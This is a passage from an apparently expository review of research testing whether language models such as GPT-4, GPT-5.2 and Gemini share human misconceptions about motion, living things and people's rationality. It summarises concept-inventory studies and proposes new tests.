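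West tested a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, which got 15 right, and interpreted its mistakes differently. Nearly all of its wrong explanations seemed random or self-contradictory, whereas a person's mistakes usually follow logically from a false assumption. On the string question, GPT-3.5 chose (a), the impetus answer. It correctly wrote that the ball would leave along the tangent, but then wrote that this direction was east and that gravity would curve the path to the west. Nothing in this explanation resembles a belief in impetus, although someone who looked only at the letter would have recorded one.

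GPT-4 got 28 of the 30 questions right, including the string question. One of its two wrong answers, about a box that someone pushes across a floor, would have been correct if air resistance mattered. When West told it to ignore air resistance, it answered correctly.

GPT-4 did much worse when a question did not sound like physics homework. Writing as a parent, West described pushing toy vehicles off a table, said the big truck landed farther than the small car, and asked if this was because the truck was bulkier. GPT-4 replied that the heavier truck would have more momentum and so travel farther. But without air resistance, the distance depends on how fast each toy leaves the table, and its mass makes no difference once it is in the air.

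This fits the prediction that a model will be right on the standard puzzle and wrong in an unfamiliar setting. But the parent had already suggested the wrong explanation, so GPT-4's answer may only reflect that suggestion. West also ran only three of these informal tests.

*ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* (Wheeler and Scherr, 2023) reported a similar split. ChatGPT's answers to standard questions were consistent with correct theory, but it often made mistakes when applying the theory to a particular system, and many of these were mistakes that students make. This pattern could come from a tacit error inherited from text, or from a model that can state the laws but mixes up directions, as GPT-3.5 did with the string, if some of its mistakes happened to match common ones.

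Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024) give the clearest report of impetus reasoning in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*. They gave GPT-4 screenshots of the 30 questions, 40 times each. In one question, a tennis player hits a ball into a strong wind, and the test-taker has to say which forces act on the ball after it has left the racquet. The force of the hit no longer acts on the ball at that point, but GPT-4 got the question right only 5 times in 40. It chose the same wrong option 24 times, and in one of those runs it explained that "the force of the hit propels the ball forward", which is much like what students with the impetus idea say.

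The question has no drawing, so GPT-4 cannot have misread one. This makes its answer some of the best evidence that a language model has made a human error about motion. Still, GPT-4 did not reason this way consistently. It had answered the same question correctly for West, who typed it in rather than using a screenshot. In Aldazharova and colleagues' own test, it was right in all 40 runs on the question about a ball thrown straight up, a standard check for the same misconception. The questions it did poorly on also did not group by misconception. But people also apply the idea of impetus inconsistently, so these inconsistencies don't rule out that GPT-4 inherited the misconception.

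Misread pictures explain more of the failures. GPT-4 averaged 57 percent across all the runs, far below its 28 out of 30 when West gave it the questions in words. There were four questions it never got right, all with drawings. On one of them, the string question, GPT-4 always chose (c), which in a student would suggest a belief in an outward push. Yet each time it correctly explained that the ball would leave in a straight line along the tangent. It had apparently mistaken the slanting line in the drawing for the tangent.

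### Fifty-four inventories in 35 languages

Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, ran a much larger study of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images. They used 54 inventories covering subjects from mechanics to quantum physics, in up to 35 languages, and submitted them as screenshots, each three times. GPT-4o averaged 71 percent in English. It beat the average for undergraduates who had taken a relevant course in 69 percent of the comparisons where student scores existed. Students did better overall in only one subject area, laboratory skills.

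Here too, images caused much of the difficulty. GPT-4o got 81 percent on questions without images and 79 percent on questions whose images were not needed, but only 49 percent when it had to interpret an image. Scores also varied widely by language. On the Force Concept Inventory, they ranged from 74 percent in Polish and Portuguese to 20 percent in Punjabi, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4o probably could not read the Punjabi questions well enough, since Punjabi texts are unlikely to contain so many more misconceptions about force.

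Kortemeyer and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o repeated its mistakes. When it got a question wrong in two of three attempts, it chose the same wrong option both times in 66 percent of cases. Choosing randomly among the four wrong options would give 25 percent. When it got all three attempts wrong, it chose the same option every time in 53 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

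So GPT-4o was not guessing, but a misconception is only one possible cause of a repeated mistake. A model may also misread the same diagram in the same way each time. Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether the wrong options GPT-4o chose most often were also the ones students chose most often, and they noted that earlier studies had found AI difficulties that were not typical of students.

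### An inventory that no model had seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) carried out all four steps in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. They used a new test of 21 questions about relative motion, such as how fast a drone appears to move to someone on a boat. The University of Trento had developed the test and given it to 267 first-year physics students. Neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online when the researchers tested three models in December 2025 and January 2026. Each model answered each question 30 times from a screenshot, for a total of 1,890 answers.

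Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent and GPT-5.2 73 percent, compared with 62 percent for the students. The ranking is not quite fair to GPT-5.2, because both Gemini models used their reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-5.2 did not. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 averaged 85 to 86 percent.

The researchers coded each answer's description of the picture, its physics, and whether its final choice followed from its reasoning. Most failures began with a misread picture. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it. GPT-5.2 chose "impossible to determine" in all 30 runs, though 84 percent of students got the question right. It had read the drone's path as slanting along the river, and its physics was correct for that path.

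The coding covers only what a model wrote about a picture, and a wrong description did not always lead to a wrong answer. On a question about water in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the picture wrongly in 23 of 30 runs and still chose the right answer every time.

A single word could also cause a failure that no folk theory of motion explains. An early English version of the test used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity theory, and GPT-5.2 got that question wrong in 97 percent of runs. After the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model got it right in 80 percent of runs.

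Tufino and colleagues concluded that the models' errors did not reproduce those of students, partly because a model that got a question wrong tended to repeat a single wrong answer, while the students' wrong answers were more spread out. This is weak evidence, because it compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from 267 people. A student who believed in impetus and answered the same question 30 times would probably give mostly the same answer too.

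The wrong options the models chose are more informative. On six of the questions, at least 30 percent of students picked the same wrong answer, which suggests a shared misconception. The table shows how GPT-5.2 did on those six questions with reasoning off.

| Question | Students right | Students' commonest wrong answer | GPT-5.2 right | GPT-5.2's commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | B (43%) | 87% | B (13%) |
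| 9 | 54% | A (38%) | 100% | none |
| 11 | 30% | C (40%) | 100% | none |
| 15 | 21% | A (30%) | 7% | E (93%) |
| 18 | 45% | A (32%) | 100% | none |
| 20 | 53% | A (42%) | 10% | B (47%) |

GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on three of these questions. On two others it did worse than the students, but its most common wrong answer was different from theirs. Its most common wrong answer matched theirs only on question 6, where it gave that answer in just 4 of 30 runs. The two Gemini models always answered that question correctly.

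In 20 cases across the full set of results, a model got a question wrong at least once. The model's most common wrong answer matched the students' in seven of them, compared with about five expected by chance. In ten of the 20 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer in more than a quarter of its runs, and none of these frequent errors matched the students' most common wrong answer.

The effect of turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode varied by question. On question 15, about the water on the frictionless slope, accuracy rose from 7 percent to 60 percent at the medium setting and 90 percent at the high one. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, it rose from 60 percent to 100 percent. Accuracy stayed below 15 percent on the drone question, presumably because more reasoning cannot help if the model misunderstands the situation to begin with. On question 20, accuracy was higher at the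 medium setting (63 percent) than at the high one (50 percent).

The improvement on question 15 shows that GPT-5.2 could work out the answer but did not do so when it answered quickly. People under time pressure similarly rely on intuition, but GPT-5.2 was not relying on the students' intuition, because its quick answer was nearly always E and their most common wrong answer was A. This looks more like a failure to use knowledge than an inherited misconception.

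### Tests of everyday physical sense

Inventories test ideas that people find hard. The models of 2024 and 2025 did worse than people on other tests, which use situations that people handle easily.

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues wrote short stories about objects and people, each with a question and four possible answers. A program varied the names and details so that models could not have memorised the stories. Each story came in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, a character gently puts down a glass ornament in one version and drops it in the other. Both versions have the same four answers, so a model that overlooks the drop can pick the answer that is right for the other version.

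The researchers gave the stories to 147 people and four OpenAI models. On stories that needed a single inference, GPT-4o was about three percentage points behind people, and the smaller models were further behind. All four models fell furthest behind people on questions about how objects function and what characters intended, but did relatively well on questions about feelings. On stories that combined two inferences, people's accuracy dropped and GPT-4o matched them overall.

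These failures do not obviously resemble human errors, since the models trailed people most on some of the things people find easy. Reporting bias could explain the trouble with function, because writers rarely explain how a cup or a lid works. GPT-4o also seems to have lacked some background knowledge, as it scored only 59 percent on questions about relevant facts, such as which objects were fragile. However, Prunty and colleagues reported accuracy without comparing the wrong answers of people and models, so they may have missed some shared errors.

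In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five models photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each tower would stay up. People were right only 66 percent of the time. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than chance, though Claude's small margin could be luck. The other three models did no better than guessing.

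People get this task wrong a third of the time, so it is a good place to look for shared errors. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that GPT-4V's judgments accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in people's judgments, while the average of the whole group accounted for about 35 percent. The 7 percent may not reflect shared errors, because two judges who are usually right will tend to agree. A better test would look only at the towers that most people got wrong and check whether the model got them wrong too.

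The models may also have had trouble seeing the blocks. In a related task with taller towers, they had to count the blocks before predicting how many would fall, and even the best model's count was off by more than one on average. A model that cannot count the blocks is unlikely to predict how they will fall, whatever theory of motion it has learned.

### What current models know, and what remains untested

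All the models described so far are now old, and the best current ones are far better at physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and would take a physicist from a neighbouring field longer. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without web access, it solved 92 percent. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-mark models' answers and found that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

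Simpler tests show the same trend. Reid and Galloway found that GPT-4o scored 69 percent on the Force Concept Inventory and GPT-5.2 scored 86 percent. A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and was sometimes 99 percent on questions that the model always got wrong.

If a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra makes a mistake about a falling package, ignorance of mechanics is no longer a plausible explanation. But TheoPhysEval provides little evidence about whether the model would make that mistake. Its problems are explicit physics questions, with the relevant quantities either given or available in the literature. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation like this only late in the work, after deciding what to ask and turning it into something to calculate. A tacit error affects those earlier steps. An agent planning a delivery, for example, has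 to notice that the drone's forward speed matters before it can calculate anything.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked nearly the reverse question, whether models can set correct physics aside. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of worlds with different laws and had to work out the rules and make predictions from them. In one world, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, and another follows Aristotle's mechanics. Both are close to people's intuitive ideas about motion.

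The models passed only 6 of 15 trials in each of these worlds, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented one. A pass required success at several stages, so the low rates could have many causes. In the more complicated world, though, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to standard physics. Their errors in formal exercises therefore seem to come from textbook physics rather than folk intuition. This counts against a deep-seated folk theory of motion, but it leaves open what the models would predict in a setting that does not prompt them to work out any laws.

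*ReactHuman* (2026) comes closer to everyday motion by putting a model in control of a simulated humanoid facing sudden hazards. The simulation pauses while the model decides, so slow models are not at a disadvantage. Across 306 scenes, the seven models tested judged objects' physical properties from their appearance and never revised those judgments after seeing how the objects moved. Larger models were no more accurate and no safer. This is a serious weakness in a robot, but it does not look like a folk theory of motion, because someone with the impetus theory draws the wrong conclusion from watching a ball move, while these models did not learn from the motion at all.

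None of these studies gives a late-2026 model the curved-tube or dropped-package problem in plain words, in a setting that does not sound like physics, and compares its mistakes with people's. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive to run. One could write the package problem as an exam question, a scene in a story and a delivery instruction, each in several dozen wordings that appear on no website. The answer choices would include landing points directly below the release point, behind it, the right distance ahead and much too far ahead. People would answer the same versions, and the models would answer each many times, with reasoning on and off.

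If the model had inherited the belief that dropped objects fall straight down, it would say the package lands directly below the point where the drone released it in the story or the instruction, but not in the exam. If it simply didn't know the physics, its mistakes would follow no consistent pattern or would appear in all three settings.

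## Testing a model for human errors about living things

The classic tests of intuitive biology are mostly short sentences and stories. Unlike many physics questions, they seldom need a drawing, so researchers can give them to a text-trained model almost unchanged. Few have done so, and most of the models they tested are now several generations old.

### Purposes in nature

In Kelemen and Rosset's 2009 experiment, undergraduates judged whether statements were good or bad explanations of why things happen. One group had to answer fast, another had a little longer, and a third had no time limit. Some statements explained things by a purpose that science does not support. Students under time pressure accepted more of these than students without a limit. They made no more mistakes on the control statements, so carelessness alone does not explain the difference.

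A later study ran the same kind of test on physical scientists from leading American universities. One statement, quoted in Newswise's *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*, was "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists also accepted more such statements when rushed, as did humanities academics. According to The Psychologist, the humanities academics accepted fewer than college students did, but no more than the scientists. Scientific training therefore seems to help no more than a long education in another field.

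The facts in the oxygen statement are correct, but the words "so that" wrongly imply a purpose. A purpose explains a living thing's feature when the benefit is part of the reason the feature exists. Birds have wings for flying in the sense that ancestors that flew better left more offspring. Animals' need for air is not part of the reason leaves release oxygen.

### The raccoon and the bee

The other classic test concerns essentialism, the belief in a fixed inner nature. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon surgically altered to look like a skunk. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) recounts that kindergartners said it was now a skunk, even if its parents or babies were raccoons. Older children and adults often look past appearance and say it is still a raccoon.

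The adults are right about the raccoon, so a model that agrees with them may simply know that surgery does not change an animal's species. To find a shared error, we need a story that most adults get wrong.

Rose and Nichols may have found a human error about living things. In their story, scientists operate on a bee, removing its wings, adding legs and giving it something for making webs. People call the creature a bee if it still makes honey, but a spider if it spins webs instead. Biologists classify animals by descent, so they would count it as a bee either way. People seem to treat what an animal is "for" as its essence.

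### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language alone could pass on essentialist beliefs. They gave the stories from several earlier experiments to GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 50 times per condition. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that most people had given.

| Story | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Keil's altered animals and objects | 49% | 42% |
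| Rose and Nichols's transformations (2019) | 75% | 48% |
| Animal raised by another species (Gelman and Wellman) | 19% | 40% |
| Animal raised by another species (Waxman and colleagues) | 7% | 27% |
| Animal that now looks and acts like another (Hampton and colleagues) | 91% | 68% |

GPT-3's answers to Keil's stories did not reliably match people's. They usually differed when one species raised another's young, and matched much more often when the story said what the creature did or was for.

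Zhang and colleagues then wrote new stories for a different version of GPT-3. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it produces no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. GPT-3 had to say whether it was a chicken or a worm. Changing the purpose raised the chance that GPT-3 chose the new name by about 80 percentage points, while changing the appearance raised it by only 11. In a second experiment, changing what the thing was made of had an effect of 46 points, compared with 26 for appearance. When all three could change, purpose mattered most, and for living things its effect was 59 points larger than that of material. BLOOM's answers showed a much weaker and more mixed pattern.

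Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs. But the chicken story only describes what the creature does, and text about decomposing organic matter often mentions worms, so a model relying on that association would also answer "worm". Zhang and colleagues consider a similar objection and reply that transformation stories are the classic test of essentialism. They assume the stories measure the same thing in a model as in a person, which is the point in dispute. The wording also makes appearance a weak clue, because saying something "looked like" a chicken often implies that it isn't one.

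Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Teleology and generics* that changing a creature's purpose affected how people classified it more than changing a behavioural, biological or social property did. A model would have to show the same pattern before we could say that it treats purpose as an essence.

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) gives another reason for doubt. It used stories about three household objects, a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In the basic mop story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up spills, and John later uses it on a spill. Other versions changed one of four things: why Jane made the object, what it was made of, what John wanted, or how he used it. The models judged whether "mop" was the right name, whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and whether the spill got wiped up.

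GPT-4's answers followed people's closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on the same seven-point scale (1 would mean the same order throughout). GPT-3's correlation was 0.67 on that scale and 0.81 with yes-or-no answers. Even in its yes-or-no answers, GPT-3 relied more on how someone used the object than on its physical structure, which mattered most when people and GPT-4 decided what to call it. So GPT-3's reliance on what the chicken-worm does may be specific to that model, rather than something any model would learn from human language.

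These experiments show how much can change from one model to the next, though they don't directly test for errors about biology, since mops really do have a purpose. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the raccoon, bee or chicken stories on a model from 2026.

The nearest recent work, *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), uses pictures. People and models that accept images rated whether a name still applied to something as its appearance changed. As the changes grew, people gave up the name for a novel thing much more readily than for a familiar one. This fits essentialism, because people assume that familiar kinds have properties that surface changes cannot remove. The models treated the two similarly and seemed to rely mostly on visual similarity. This is some evidence against human-style essentialism in newer models, although models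 may respond differently to pictures than to stories.

### Pigs are pink

Ordinary sentences about animals may teach overgeneralisation without stating any theory of biology. "Pigs are pink" is a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. People can accept a generic on partial evidence and then apply it almost as if it began with "all". They accept "Pigs are pink" even though many pigs are black, brown or spotted, and they don't give it up after meeting a black pig. But a child who has heard only the generic will probably expect the next pig to be pink.

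In a 2002 study, Gelman and colleagues told four-year-olds and adults that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" had an unfamiliar property. Both groups were most willing to extend the property to a new bear after hearing "all bears", less willing after "bears" alone, and least willing after "some bears".

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that accept images. They first checked whether ten models could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". Many models failed the second check because they tended to deny that all the objects in a scene shared a property, even when they did. Only two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL passed both checks. These two showed the human order, and they extended generics more readily for animals and other animate things than for inanimate ones. Sentences with similar meanings,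 such as "Bears are daxable" and "A bear is daxable", also produced similar activity in the larger model's middle layers.

This shows that the two models read generics roughly as people do, which is usually sensible. Whether they overgeneralise is still unknown, because "daxable" is an invented property and there is no true figure for how many bears have it. Testing for overgeneralisation would require real properties with known frequencies, such as the colour of pigs on farms.

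*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) comes closer to such a test and also examines the models' training text. It uses 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow, and measures how much probability a model gives the feature after different openings. The score is the log-probability of the feature word minus that of the model's most likely next word, so it is zero when the feature is the most likely word. A model that handles the generic "Airplanes are fast" flexibly should give "fast" about the same score after "Red airplanes are" as after "Airplanes are", a lower score after "Airplanes with broken engines are", and the lowest after "Slow airplanes are".

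Mun and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia model and two of OLMo 3, all with public training data. Larger models handled irrelevant details like "red" better, and the best Pythia models passed that comparison for 95.5 percent of pairs. But models of every size ranked the broken engine below the irrelevant detail only 45 to 58 percent of the time, close to chance, so they were overgeneralising. They also usually gave "fast" a higher probability after "slow airplanes" than after the broken engine, perhaps because opposites often appear together in text.

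Scores were only weakly related to the wording of the training text. Mun and colleagues sampled up to 4,000 excerpts for each pair and sorted those that mentioned both the category and the feature by how they expressed the connection. Pairs that appeared more often as bare generics tended to score slightly worse, but the correlations were no stronger than −0.14 and could be due to chance. For hamsters and nocturnal, one of the lowest-scoring pairs, 40 percent of the excerpts were bare generics, compared with a median of about 1 percent across all pairs.

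Mun and colleagues then trained a small model from scratch on children's stories, adding sentences about invented categories, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. A version that saw only repeated generics passed the comparison testing whether it still applied the feature when given irrelevant details 90 percent of the time. However, a detail that should have made the feature more likely, like a strong engine, did so only 3 percent of the time. A mixture of generics, examples, exceptions and explanations gave the best overall result, though only by a few points.

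Repetition made the model more rigid. But under every training mixture, the small model lowered its expectation after a weakening detail at least 86 percent of the time, so it still responded to details such as the broken engine. The evidence that bare generics cause overgeneralisation is therefore mixed. It also has limited bearing on folk biology, because many of the 199 pairs concern objects or stereotypes about nationality and gender.

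### When talk of purpose is not a mistake

Before counting purpose-based answers as errors, a tester has to deal with an objection that ojalehto, Waxman and Medin raised in *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013). They questioned the usual view that someone who says rain clouds are for giving animals water thinks of nature as designed, the way a hammer is. Young children and adults with little Western schooling tend to accept such statements. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation* (2008), Casler and Kelemen studied Romani adults in Romania to find out whether people outgrow these explanations with age or only with education.

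ojalehto and colleagues think this view is hard to square with two other findings. Infants already distinguish living things from manufactured ones, so it would be odd for schoolchildren to confuse them. And many Indigenous people who talk about nature in this way know far more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults do.

One suggestion is that the statements often describe relationships from a particular point of view. A biology teacher might reject the statement that pine trees grow in the California mountains because they are homes for birds, since pines grow from seeds. But birds spread the pines' seeds and eat insects that harm the trees, and pines do badly where the birds have left. To a bird, the tree is a home, even if nobody designed it as one. If this is what people mean, they should readily accept several purposes for the same thing, depending on whose needs they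 consider, whether or not they believe in a designer.

On this reading, a "yes" to a purpose statement can have two meanings, and a model trained on both ecology texts and children's books might produce it in either sense. Scoring every accepted purpose as an error would therefore overcount errors. Statements about relationships like that of the pine and the bird make especially poor test items, because the benefit to one species affects how well the other grows. Some purpose statements are still incorrect, however. Kelemen and Rosset asked for good explanations of why something happens, and it is wrong to say that animals' needs caused trees to produce oxygen.

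### A test for current models

No published study appears to have given a language model Kelemen and Rosset's task or a concept inventory on evolution. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "teleological bias" for a different error, treating an interrupted action as finished, as when a model infers that a house was built even though a storm destroyed the frame.

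A usable test of purpose-based explanation could consist of several dozen sets of four statements like these:

| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trees have leaves so that they can capture light. | Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. |
| Physical cause | Trees produce oxygen because photosynthesis splits water. | Trees produce oxygen because they burn sugar. |

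The model would judge each statement in a separate conversation, so that one answer could not influence the next. If it had the human bias, it would accept both purpose statements but reject the false causal one. Accepting all four statements would suggest that it agrees with whatever it reads, while rejecting both purpose statements would suggest that it rejects any statement containing "so that".

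When the model accepted an unsound claim about purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, the tester would ask a follow-up question, such as whether trees would still produce oxygen if there had never been any animals. If the model said yes, its first answer probably meant only that animals benefit from the oxygen. If it said no, it was treating that benefit as a cause of the oxygen production, which is the error that matters.

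People would answer the same items with and without a time limit. A model has no direct equivalent, but testers can compare its answers with reasoning on and off. Switching reasoning on or off may also change other settings. Tufino and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning for their main physics test because OpenAI's interface did not let them control the temperature with reasoning on. The tester should then compare the model's results with people's item by item, since an inherited bias should be strongest on the purposes that people find most tempting.

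Testing for essentialism, the belief that a species has one shared nature, requires a different kind of question, in which the error would change an explanation. Suppose a farmer writes that an insecticide kills fewer beetles than it did five years ago and asks why. Someone who holds this belief may say that the beetles got used to the chemical, as if each had grown tougher. The usual explanation is that a few beetles could already survive it and left more offspring. A multiple-choice inventory could offer both answers, and the tester would also have the model advise the farmer in its own words. If the model writes that the beetles "built up a tolerance", that may only be a figure of speech, so the tester should ask it whether any of the beetles could have survived the chemical before the first spraying.

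## Testing what a model believes about people

Researchers can test whether a model believes popular myths about the mind by asking it whether they are true. The assumption that people act rationally is tacit, so testing for it means asking the model to predict what people will do and comparing its predictions with what they did. Models do well on the myths, but they tend to predict that people will act more rationally than they do.

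### Fifty myths of popular psychology

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether myths about psychology were true or false, and counted "true" as belief. The myths came from a 2009 book by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues that debunks 50 popular beliefs, such as that lie detectors work and that handwriting reveals personality.

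The researchers also gave the models a passage to read with each statement. In one condition, a search engine picked the passage from a general collection of web pages. In two others, a model wrote a passage supporting or refuting the myth. The table shows how many myths each model accepted.

| Model | No passage | Web passage | Supporting passage | Refuting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
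| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 20% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 41% | 8% |

In an earlier study, psychology students accepted far more of the same myths. Junior students accepted 63 percent and senior students accepted 51 percent. In a survey of 829 people, the acceptance rate was 43 percent.

The models' answers also depended on how the user phrased the statement. They accepted the most myths when it began with "I truly believe" and generally the fewest when it began with "I'm very sceptical of". The phrasing made much less difference when the models had a web passage to read.

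Koopman and Zuccon interpret the near-zero rates after a refuting passage as evidence that the models had already learned the refutations. But three of the four models also agreed with supporting passages about half the time, so some of the effect may just be agreement with whatever the passage says. An agent that reads web pages as it works could therefore act on a myth it would reject if asked directly.

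Another problem is that the answer key marks every statement on the list as false, so a model that always answered "false" would get a perfect score. Mixing in true statements that sound like myths would fix this. TruthfulQA has a milder version of the same flaw.

Some of the "myths" are also disputable. One is that psychiatric labels "stigmatize and cause harm to people", and they do harm some people, even if a diagnosis helps most patients. Another is that people can learn new information while asleep. Experiments have taught sleepers to associate a tone with a smell, though nobody can learn a language such as French that way. Whether intelligence tests are biased against certain groups depends on what "biased" means, and whether criminal profiling "helps solve cases" depends on how much it has to help to count.

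Koopman and Zuccon's printed list has 49 statements, so a rate of 8 percent means a model accepted four. A well-informed person could also accept four, because a few of the items are doubtful. The two best models may therefore have no real misconceptions on this test, but the students' rates are too high for those items to explain. This fits the prediction that explicit myths fade.

### Predicting which gamble people will choose

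Psychologists often study decision-making by offering people gambles. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $11. The gamble's expected value, the sum of its payouts each multiplied by its probability, is 0.5 × $11 = $5.50. Someone who always maximises expected value will take the gamble, so a forecaster who assumes that people are rational in this sense will predict that everyone takes it.

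Most people probably won't choose a 50 percent chance of $11 over a certain $5. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that the subjective value of a sum of money is the sum raised to the power 0.88, and that people treat a 50 percent chance as if it were about 42 percent. The certain $5 is then worth 5^0.88, or 4.1, and the gamble is worth 0.42 × 11^0.88, or 3.5. By these estimates, the typical person would take the $5 until the prize reached about $13.40, so a forecast based on expected value is wrong about that person for prizes between $10 and that amount.

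*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models make this mistake. The researchers used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large record of people's choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. Five models predicted what a person would choose, and the researchers compared these predictions with people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. The table gives rank correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

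| Who is choosing or predicting | Match with people's choices | Match with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always maximise expected value, and they didn't. It made the same mistake when the prompt gave the person's age and sex. When the researchers asked it about a monkey instead, its predictions moved away from expected value and matched real people better, at 0.63. (An appendix table on temperature settings gives GPT-4o's match with expected value as only 0.54. Several figures in that table are identical to those for the match with people, so it is probably a copying error.)

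Every model except the smallest had learned something about people beyond the rule. These models' correlations with people's choices were higher than the rule's, which is only 0.48.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not much closer to people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo's match with expected value fell to 0.41, and its match with people fell slightly, to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these GPT-4 Turbo predictions. The best fit suggested that the model usually predicted choices as if people weighed probabilities correctly, but sometimes as if they ignored them. People distort probabilities in a different way, so these predictions look more like a knowledge gap than an inherited error.

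A second experiment reversed the task, so the models had to infer what a person liked from a choice they had made. It came from a 2017 study by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular colour. Taking a bag with one black candy over a bag with four other colours suggests a strong liking for black, but taking the only bag on offer is no evidence of what someone likes. Another version replaced the candy with electric shocks, so that people would want to avoid everything on offer.

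People's rankings were almost exactly those that follow from assuming the chooser was rational. GPT-4o's rankings, again with step-by-step reasoning, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for candy and 0.87 for shocks. In the shock version, they matched the best rational theory less closely, at 0.74, so GPT-4o tended to depart from the theory in the same way people did.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models share people's expectations of one another but do not behave as people do. Models could easily learn these expectations from text. A novelist gives a character a motive and has the character act on it, and a reporter explains a politician's vote by what the politician stood to gain. A model trained on many such accounts would learn how writers explain behaviour. Detailed records of what people do when offered two gambles are much rarer. Of the tacit errors that researchers have tested,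 the assumption that people are rational is therefore the clearest candidate for one that models inherit.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they did not ask people to predict other people's choices on the same gambles. A 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be closer to maximising expected value than they are themselves, but still correctly predict which way others will depart from it. Someone who avoids risk expects others to avoid it too, but less strongly. GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value almost exactly, so its error may be a larger version of the one people make. The candy task has no wrong answers, so it cannot show whether the model shares people's mistake. It is sensible to assume that people pick the candy they like, so a close match there shows only a shared assumption.

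### Other explanations for the rational bias

The prompt may explain some of the result, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that followed this wording literally would calculate expected values regardless of what it had learned about people.

The payment rules matter to this explanation because the option with the higher expected value could pay a smaller average bonus. The prompt said that people would receive 10 percent of their winnings as a bonus, and nothing if they lost. Suppose the options are a certain $5, or equal chances of winning $20 and losing $12. The certain option has the higher expected value, $5 against $4, but it pays a bonus of only 50 cents, while the gamble pays an average of $1. A rational person who wanted the bonus would gamble. A model that predicted the certain $5 would be applying a textbook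 formula without considering what the person stood to gain.

Training in mathematics could produce such a habit. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal maximiser of expected value. Leading models without reasoning training stayed below 0.5, and people were at 0.14 on these gambles, which the researchers had picked to bring out human departures from the ideal. When they compared versions of open models with and without reasoning training, mathematical training seemed to explain the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise.

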